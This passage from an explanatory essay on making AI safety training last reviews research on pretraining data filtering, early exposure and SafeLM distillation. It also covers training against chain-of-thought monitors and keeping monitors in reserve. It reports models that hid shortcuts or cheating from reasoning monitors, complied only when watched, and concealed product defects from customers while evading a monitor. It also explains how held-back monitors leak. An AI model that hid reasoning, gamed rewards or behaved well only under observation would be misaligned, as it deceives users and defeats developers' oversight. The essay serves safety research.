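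Their figures don't quite establish that. They argue that a fair test should use the fastest version of each model, but they tried a faster version of only the filtered one. Even then, it finished six points behind the unfiltered model on new questions, though with 100 questions and three runs that gap could be chance. They also used the full set of questions, including those that can be guessed. A model that learned only to pick the longest answer would score about 46%, so the filtered model's 45.3% may reflect little knowledge of biology. Training for 293 updates on exam questions is also a very different test from training for 10,000 steps on scientific papers.

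The experiment shows that a rewrite that takes little compute can speed up recovery, so recovery may take less time than measured on the released weights. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering may still slow recovery in practice. O'Brien and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply.

The challenge hardly affects the result for harmless training, because an ordinary customer has no reason to rewrite the weights first. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, another team (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found the same durability. When they trained a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on school maths problems, its score on hazardous biology rose only from 24.6% to 25.2%. The score of a different model, which had unlearned the subject after pretraining, rose from 28.1% to 36.3%.

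### Suppression during pretraining

A developer can also train a model against a subject during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi first removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. Then, after every 50 ordinary updates, they made one update of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents to push the model away from medicine. This crude method had ruined a finished Qwen model, but it did little general damage when spread through pretraining.

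This method's advantage over filtering alone grew with model size. For models with 113 million weights, bringing medical knowledge back took three times as much medical text as after filtering alone. The ratio was about four at 224 million weights, 14 at 521 million and 20 at a billion. Neither filtering alone nor unlearning after pretraining became more durable with size. Acting early and leaving something in the weights that opposes the subject worked much better than only keeping the subject out, as we would expect if vaccination is a better model for prevention than isolation.

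Recovery still took little training in absolute terms. The billion-weight model needed about 2.1 million tokens of medical text, roughly one ten-thousandth of its pretraining, and with filtering alone it needed 100,000. Both figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two teams used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, and some of the improvement probably comes from learning the articles' style, which a model can do without learning many facts.

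Finer filtering shows a similar gap between its initial effect on what a model learns and how long that effect lasts. Rathi and Radford removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026). For their largest models, they report a 7,000-fold slowdown on medicine, measured in computing power, and the effect grew with model size. When Glarou and Jaggi tried token filtering on a model with a billion weights, recovery took only twice as much medical text as it did after document filtering.

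In Glarou and Jaggi's smaller models, suppression that started later in pretraining was more durable for the same general loss, perhaps because the network had by then separated medicine from other subjects. At 521 million weights, suppression from the beginning of pretraining was about 85% as durable as suppression that started late, and it did less harm to biology and general knowledge.

### Teaching the wanted behaviour early

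Prevention can also mean teaching good behaviour before bad behaviour becomes established. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested whether what a model learns early lasts longer. They pretrained small models on web text, mixing in data on a target subject, such as music, for some of them. They then trained all the models on that subject and finally fine-tuned them on another, such as chemistry.

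Before the chemistry training, the models were almost equally good at music, regardless of how much music data they had been trained on early. Afterwards, those with more early exposure had forgotten less. A developer who compared the models only at release would have seen no reason to prefer early exposure. Its benefit remained when the total amount of music data was fixed, so it didn't simply come from more training on music. Putting all the data in the later stage gave the best immediate performance, but moving some of it into pretraining gave better retention.

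Their explanation uses the same arithmetic as the two-weight model above. In a simple two-layer network, a feature whose weights are both zero can't start to grow. Without early exposure, the music-specific features stay at zero, so later music training has to alter features shared with other subjects, and chemistry training then alters them again. Even a small share of music in pretraining can start the music-specific features growing. Chemistry training doesn't use those features, so it doesn't change them.

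The experiments measured how well models of up to a billion weights predict text, and didn't test refusals or other safety behaviour. If the explanation is right, it applies to unwanted behaviour too. Abilities learned in pretraining would have features of their own, while refusal training added at the end would depend on shared features that the next update changes. This may partly explain why later training undoes refusals so easily. But training early may not be enough to make learning last. When Rosati and colleagues gave a small model one block of training on a task, followed by other training, the model generally took longer to relearn the task if the block had come earlier. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, spread the early lessons through pretraining and then repeated them.

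The nearest test on safety behaviour uses SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights. Its developers rewrote unsafe web pages instead of deleting them. Moderately unsafe pages became safer text with more context, and the worst became refusals or educational articles. Shang and colleagues compared SafeLM with an ordinary model of the same size. After pretraining, both models had the same safety training and then one pass through a set of school maths problems. The figures are the average share of harmful requests each model helped with and a general score averaged over four tests.

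| Model | Harmful answers before maths | Harmful answers after maths | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pretraining | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Ordinary pretraining | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Ordinary pretraining, taught by SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

SafeLM kept its refusals far better than the ordinary model, but it was also much weaker. It scored 26.6% on a general knowledge test where guessing scores 25%, and a model that weak may fail to give harmful help because it lacks the ability.

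The last row of the table suggests that a finished model can acquire some of this durability. Shang and colleagues had the ordinary model write continuations to safety-related prompts, and trained it to match SafeLM's probabilities for each next token. It kept its general abilities, and its refusals lasted better than after normal safety training. Harmful answers rose to over 15% after the maths training when the researchers replaced SafeLM with a model that had only late safety training, or when they trained the ordinary model on answers SafeLM had written.

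This complicates the distinction between prevention and suppression, because the student was trained on ordinary web text first and learned its safer behaviour afterwards. How a model learns to refuse may therefore matter as much as when it does. The benefit was smaller for larger students from another model family. Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 11.9% of the time after the maths training, compared with 16.7% after normal safety training and the same maths. Once a fifth of the maths examples had been replaced with harmful ones, the student did no better than a model with normal safety training, while SafeLM was still much safer.

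Shang and colleagues also used the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model as a teacher, to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model that had already learned it. The student scored 31.3% on the subject, which means slightly less knowledge was removed than with ordinary unlearning, but its score rose only to 32.0% after the maths training. They didn't report its score after training on biology itself.

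### OpenAI's experiment on a larger model

The results for safety pretraining come from small models, and an experiment on a larger one was mostly negative. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported on three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. During midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training, one copy trained on 230,000 invented documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AI systems choose to behave well. Another trained on a similar set in which they behave badly, and the third trained on neither. All three then had the same training in reasoning, with no safety training that might hide the differences.

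On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on documents about good behaviour first and the one trained on documents about bad behaviour last. The differences were smaller than an earlier study had found with the same documents, and tended to fade during the reasoning training. In ordinary conversations, the two copies trained on extra documents mostly scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as the copy without them. On one test, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour. When the copies worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

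OpenAI suggests that training on text about AI misbehaviour of either sort may have made the subject more familiar to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. It also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that starting earlier might work better. The documents were stories and articles about AI systems, whereas SafeLM's training included refusals of the kind the tests measured. The experiment is therefore evidence against one form of early training, and particularly against the hope that stories about good AI systems will make an agent behave well.

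### Deciding before the behaviour is known

Prevention requires a decision before anyone has seen the model misbehave. A developer can foresee that knowledge of biological weapons will be a problem, and can list words for filtering out documents about them. It would have been much harder to foresee that a counselling model would begin most of its replies with "Okay", and no set of web pages teaches that habit. Many such faults first appear in reinforcement learning, after pretraining is over. Correcting a mistake in the filter requires pretraining again, whereas ten examples were enough to restore one model's refusals.

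Filters also remove things that people want. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded about one document in twelve, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this may have effects that standard tests miss. Medicine and biology overlap so much that it is hard to remove one from a model without damaging the other. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering raised the loss on medical questions by 1.27 and on biology questions by 0.44. Adding suppression during pretraining brought these increases to 4.09 and 0.59, so it was fairly selective but still left the model slightly worse at biology.

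A model that knows nothing about a danger might also be worse at recognising it. Researchers who filtered out toxic text have suggested this as a reason for their disappointing results. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still learn appropriate behaviour on medical subjects, so the problem doesn't seem to arise for every kind of knowledge.

A filtered model's ability to use supplied documents can be an advantage if the model runs only on the developer's computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, but not other users, a version connected to a database of the missing knowledge. This would preserve the wanted uses without putting the knowledge in the weights. The approach offers no control over an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can supply the documents.

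## Training against detectors, and keeping some in reserve

A penalty can act only on what a detector picks up. Training against a detector may reduce the unwanted behaviour, or only the sign the detector relies on. The detector fires less often in both cases, so a drop in detections doesn't show which has happened. Malaria control has had the same problem.

### Mosquitoes that bite elsewhere

Treated bed nets kill mosquitoes that come indoors to bite sleeping people. A mosquito with no tolerance of the insecticide can still survive by biting outdoors or when people are up. In *Changes in Anopheles funestus Biting Behavior Following Universal Coverage of Long-Lasting Insecticidal Nets in Benin* (2012), Moiroux and colleagues sampled *Anopheles funestus*, one of Africa's main malaria mosquitoes, in two villages before and after all households received nets. The share biting outdoors rose from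 45% to 68% within a year in one village but did not change in the other. After three years, the midpoint of the night's biting in both villages had moved from 2 or 3 a.m. to 5 a.m.

Biologists call this behavioural avoidance. It counts as resistance if the mosquitoes inherit it, but individual mosquitoes may also change their habits when they find most sleepers protected. The two are hard to distinguish from catches alone. A team that caught mosquitoes only indoors would have overestimated how much the nets reduced their numbers, because some had moved outdoors.

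### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers use monitors to read the reasoning that models write before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too. Shortcuts are solutions that earn the reward without doing the task properly.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives measurements from a small run that was not part of any production model. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features suggesting a shortcut became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

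The 61% fall was in vocabulary, and the number of openly discussed shortcuts probably fell much less. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, matching the change in its solutions. Then the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought the training was fixing the fault. Google could tell that it wasn't, because it had a separate measure based on the solutions.

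In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. It may not have caused the extra shortcuts, which the ordinary reward could have encouraged anyway. The model also need not have concealed anything on purpose, because more than a tenth of its shortcuts already went unmentioned and training could favour those examples from the first update.

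The size of the effect may differ between companies. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Gemini models have generally been better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and that nobody knew this about Gemini 3.1 Pro at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist.

OpenAI had produced a similar result deliberately. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. Mild pressure helped somewhat. Under stronger pressure, the model kept cheating but the monitor could no longer detect it.

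Baker and colleagues recommended training only against monitors that see the model's outputs but not its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this training can still obscure the model's reasoning. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may also learn to produce safe-looking reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning also tends to lead to safe-looking answers, so rewarding those answers reinforces the reasoning that preceded them, whether or not it was accurate. The paper proposes a remedy for each problem.

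*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* separates rewards that conflict with readable reasoning from those that support it or are unrelated to it, and predicts that only the conflicting rewards make reasoning less readable. In one of its tests, a model had to keep track of coin flips, and a length penalty made its reasoning too abbreviated to interpret. The penalty had nothing to do with misbehaviour, so a developer who was only trying to save money could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

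### Good behaviour only under observation

A model's behaviour can also come to depend on whether it is being watched even when the reward isn't faulty. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6, an open model, four traits that ordinary training might plausibly produce. The trained model aims to help as many people as possible over time, treats rules as means to an end, acts on probabilities instead of worst cases, and can tell from its surroundings whether anyone is monitoring it. None of the training examples showed it behaving differently when unwatched.

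Hadida and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to enforce company rules that limit how much the model helps. The suppressed behaviour was help beyond what the rules allowed, such as recommending a free plan to a customer who doesn't need the paid one. A file in each task stated whether a reviewer was watching, and the rules included a warning that a violation could get the model taken out of service. The measure is the model's compliance rate when monitored minus its rate when unmonitored, in percentage points.

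| Company rule | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Always recommend the paid plan | 10 | 95 |
| Leave code errors unfixed for free users | 1 | 61 |
| Pass sensitive questions to a weaker model | 18 | 43 |

Every training episode was monitored, so a model that always complied and one that complied only when watched earned the same reward. Training therefore favoured neither behaviour, and the starting traits seem to have determined which one emerged. A control model without the first three traits developed no gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance under two of the rules. It developed some gap under the third, apparently because it was following the policy rather than reasoning about the monitor.

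The habit carried over between all three tasks, but not to an independent test in which the model's own survival was at stake. The result reproduced fully on one Qwen model, partly on a larger one, and not at all on Nvidia's Nemotron models. Hadida and colleagues had picked traits and wordings likely to produce the effect, so the experiment shows that it can happen, but not how often it would.

A developer could reduce the problem by also scoring episodes in which nobody seems to be watching, which would give the two kinds of model different rewards. This works only while the model believes it is unwatched, and anti-scheming training has already made some models more likely to say that they are being tested.

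### When training on a detector helps

A detector's signal is often the best available information about what is wrong with a model, and refusing to use it has drawbacks. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues that developers should be more willing to train on imperfect signs of good behaviour, while accepting that this also partly selects for hidden misbehaviour.

A short calculation shows what each side needs to be true. Suppose that a developer's training methods yield a well-behaved model with probability *g*, a misbehaving model that the detector catches with probability *c*, and a misbehaving model that it misses with probability *h*. Training against the detector eliminates the ones it catches. Let *R* be the factor by which this training multiplies the odds of a well-behaved model over a hidden misbehaving one. The new probability of a hidden one is

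*h*′ = *h* / (*h* + *Rg*)

If the training removes only what the detector sees, *R* is 1 and both remaining kinds become more likely. The risk of hidden misbehaviour stays the same or falls only if

*R* ≥ 1 + *c*/*g*

The table takes two developers who both start with a 10% chance of hidden misbehaviour.

| Well-behaved | Caught | Hidden, if *R* = 1 | Hidden, if *R* = 3 | *R* needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
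| 60% | 30% | 14% | 5% | 1.5 |
| 30% | 60% | 25% | 10% | 3 |

The more likely a developer's methods are to produce a model whose misbehaviour the detector catches, the more the training has to do to address the cause. That probability is taken across the different models the developer might have ended up with. More caught cases give the training more examples to learn from, but bad answers from most of the models a developer trains are more alarming than a thousand from a single model.

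Nobody knows how to measure *R* well. One approach would be to train against a single detector and measure how much worse several others become at finding the remaining misbehaviour. If they still work, the training probably didn't just teach concealment. However, detectors with a shared weakness could all fail together, as with generalist resistance.

There is some evidence on what raises *R*. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found both honesty and evasion. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or when training held the model close to its original behaviour. The detector responded to whether a statement was true, but it also relied to some extent on superficial cues, which training can exploit without making the model more truthful.

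Whether to train against a detector also depends on how much harm would follow if the model learned to evade it. If a counselling model learns to hide its habit of beginning replies with "Okay", hardly anyone is worse off, so training against a detector for such habits is a reasonable gamble. Hidden deception is much worse than visible deception, which at least gives the developer a reason not to release the model. Even training against harmless habits carries some risk if it affects the written reasoning that the deception monitor reads.

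### Judging finished models

A developer can instead save the detector for deciding whether to keep a finished model. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 ideas, nine aligned models and nine misaligned ones would pass. So if the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea, the first model to pass is aligned half the time. If the developer trains against the test instead, and misaligned models easily learn to pass it, every model passes and only 10% are aligned.

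The advantage depends on those numbers. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. In the original example, about 18 of the 100 ideas pass, so the developer would need five or six complete training runs on average to get one that passes. A company spending billions of dollars on each run is unlikely to accept that. The ideas also have to be fairly independent, because discarding a run and starting again may change little if every run uses nearly the same method.

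*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that training on a test can also make alignment more common in the first place. For any method of training,

odds of alignment after passing = (pass rate if aligned / pass rate if misaligned) × odds before the test

Holding the test back gives 9 × (1/9) = 1, or even odds. If training on the test makes it useless, so that the ratio falls from 9 to 1, the training must raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 50% to match that result. If the ratio falls only to 3, a rise to 25% is enough. Such a rise seems most achievable early in training, when a model is too weak to fake a good result and its values may still be easy to change. The same post suggests using good tests on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas to abandon before a final run.

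### Reserve drugs and sentinel crops

The World Health Organization classifies some antibiotics as "reserve" drugs, for use only when other treatments are inadequate. Bacteria rarely exposed to a drug have little chance to evolve resistance to it. But the policy covers use in patients, and bacteria are also exposed to antibiotics on farms. Colistin is a reserve drug, yet farmers in China fed it to pigs for years to make them grow faster. In 2015, researchers there reported a gene for colistin resistance that bacteria could pass to one another. They found the gene in pigs, meat and hospital patients.

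Chassang proposes an equivalent for AI. If companies release their strongest models widely and at once, other agents can adapt to them. He suggests keeping the models available for monitoring and intervention more capable than those in general use, so that they remain unfamiliar to the agents they may have to control.

Reserve monitors differ from reserve drugs because using a drug selects for resistance, whereas a monitor can check millions of answers without changing the model that wrote them. A monitor loses its value when its verdicts influence training, or when agents share what they have learned about it. A developer can therefore use a reserve monitor as often as it likes, provided it controls where the results go. A stronger model that a company keeps in reserve may well miss the same things as its released model, so holding a model back doesn't make its judgement independent.

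Farming has a closer parallel in the sentinel plot, a small planting used to measure resistance. US regulators require companies that sell Bt crops to monitor resistance, and the companies do this mainly by testing larvae in laboratories and investigating damaged fields. *Extended Sentinel Monitoring of Helicoverpa zea Resistance to Cry and Vip3Aa Toxins* (Dively, Kuhar and colleagues, 2023) says that early reports from this monitoring showed no strong evidence of change in the corn earworm's resistance, though the moth later proved widely resistant to several toxins.

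Dively and colleagues used Bt sweet corn, which attracts the moth more than ordinary field corn does. Between 2020 and 2022, volunteers planted it beside nearly identical corn without the toxins in 146 trials across the United States and Canada. The measure is simple:

resistant share = larvae per Bt ear / larvae per ordinary ear

A value near 0 means the toxin still works, and a value near 1 means it has no effect. For the older toxins, many sites had more larvae in the Bt ears than in the ordinary ones. The newest toxin, Vip3Aa, still gave good control, but the estimated frequency of resistance alleles was 11.5% in the Gulf states and 3.2% further north. If resistance is recessive, about 1.3% of insects in the Gulf states and 0.1% further north would have the two copies of the allele needed to survive. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers counted any live larva in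 a damaged ear as possibly resistant, but they are still a warning about resistance, even though the crop had not yet failed.

The plots are presumably too small to add much selection pressure. The AI counterpart is a monitor that a developer never uses in training. The developer runs it on every new version of a model and, for comparison, on a version without the suppression.

### How a held-back monitor leaks

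Deciding to keep a monitor out of training is not enough to keep it out. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the training signal. The reasoning of the earlier Opus 4 was also exposed, seemingly because it was unclear whether avoiding this was a priority.

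OpenAI made a similar mistake and reported no change in its measure of how well monitors could read the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains how that measure could miss a harmful effect. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a misaligned goal in only one in a thousand of those episodes, training could teach it to stop mentioning the goal, and a general measure of readability would barely change. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered this unlikely.

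Choosing between checkpoints is a less obvious leak. Suppose one checkpoint in 100 has a fault that the monitor misses, and such checkpoints always get the best score. A developer who keeps the best-scoring of 20 independent checkpoints will pick a faulty one 18% of the time (1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>). This effect is weaker than that of a penalty during training. In the earlier example, where each update multiplied the odds of an undetectable variant by about 7.4, two updates would take it from 1% to 36%. But the effect of selection accumulates when each new model starts from the last checkpoint chosen.

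Hadida and colleagues chose their checkpoints by reward alone, as a developer protecting a reserve monitor would. In some runs, the gap between watched and unwatched behaviour then shrank with further training, so a developer who had looked at that gap could have picked a better checkpoint. A reserve monitor is useless if it never influences a decision, just as a reserve antibiotic is useless to a patient who can't have it. It seems sensible to save the monitor for a few important decisions, such as whether to release a model, and to record each use.

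Leaks can also happen without the monitor's scores. A similar monitor may already be part of training, and what the model learns from that one may carry over to this one. People can also pass the signal on, for instance by writing new training examples after every alarm.

A description of a monitor may be enough to make a model's reasoning harder to read. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reproduces a customer-support model that learned from invented documents to conceal product defects. Some of the documents described a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor found plans to conceal defects. The model's reasoning became harder to read, even though the documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning and no training penalised the reasoning. The model denied the defect in 55.6% of conversations about a faulty product, and the monitor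 caught only 39.5% of those denials, so it missed a deception in about a third of the conversations. Developers who publish details of their monitors may want to keep those pages out of the training data.

### Continual adaptation instead of a reserve

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R²AI*, argue that safety should keep adapting as a model becomes more capable, much like an immune system adapting to new infections. They reject the aim of lasting suppression because they think no fixed safeguard can anticipate every danger. Their plan begins with a model that is verifiably safe within a stated margin. Every upgrade includes simulated attacks and training on the failures they reveal, and must bring the model back within that margin. If a danger exceeds what the safeguards can handle, the developer halts the system, redraws the margin and rebuilds from a verified checkpoint. They distinguish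 this from evolution in a population because they want to improve one persistent system instead of discarding unsafe ones.

The customer-support model provides some evidence for this view. After 700 more steps of training, it disclosed defects more often, and the monitor could catch its remaining deceptions more easily. Training with one term removed from the loss eliminated the deception in that test. So at least some damage to a monitor can be repaired, although this was one artificial fault and the developers knew what it was.

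*R²AI* reports no experiments testing its plan, which relies on every upgrade staying within the safety margin. If each upgrade has a 99% chance of doing so, the chance that 50 in a row succeed is about 61%. The developer must also be able to tell when an upgrade has fallen outside the margin. If the model is trained on every failure the tests reveal, a good result may eventually show only that it has learned to pass the tests. Sun and colleagues point out that an organism can survive some failures of its immune system, whereas an advanced AI system might not survive its first catastrophic failure, or might leave others unable to recover from it.

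A developer can combine continual adaptation with a held-back monitor. The developer would train on failures found by one set of tests and use a different set to check whether the repairs had worked, replacing a test once its results had influenced training. Neither method would reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the original suppression has to last in those copies without repairs.
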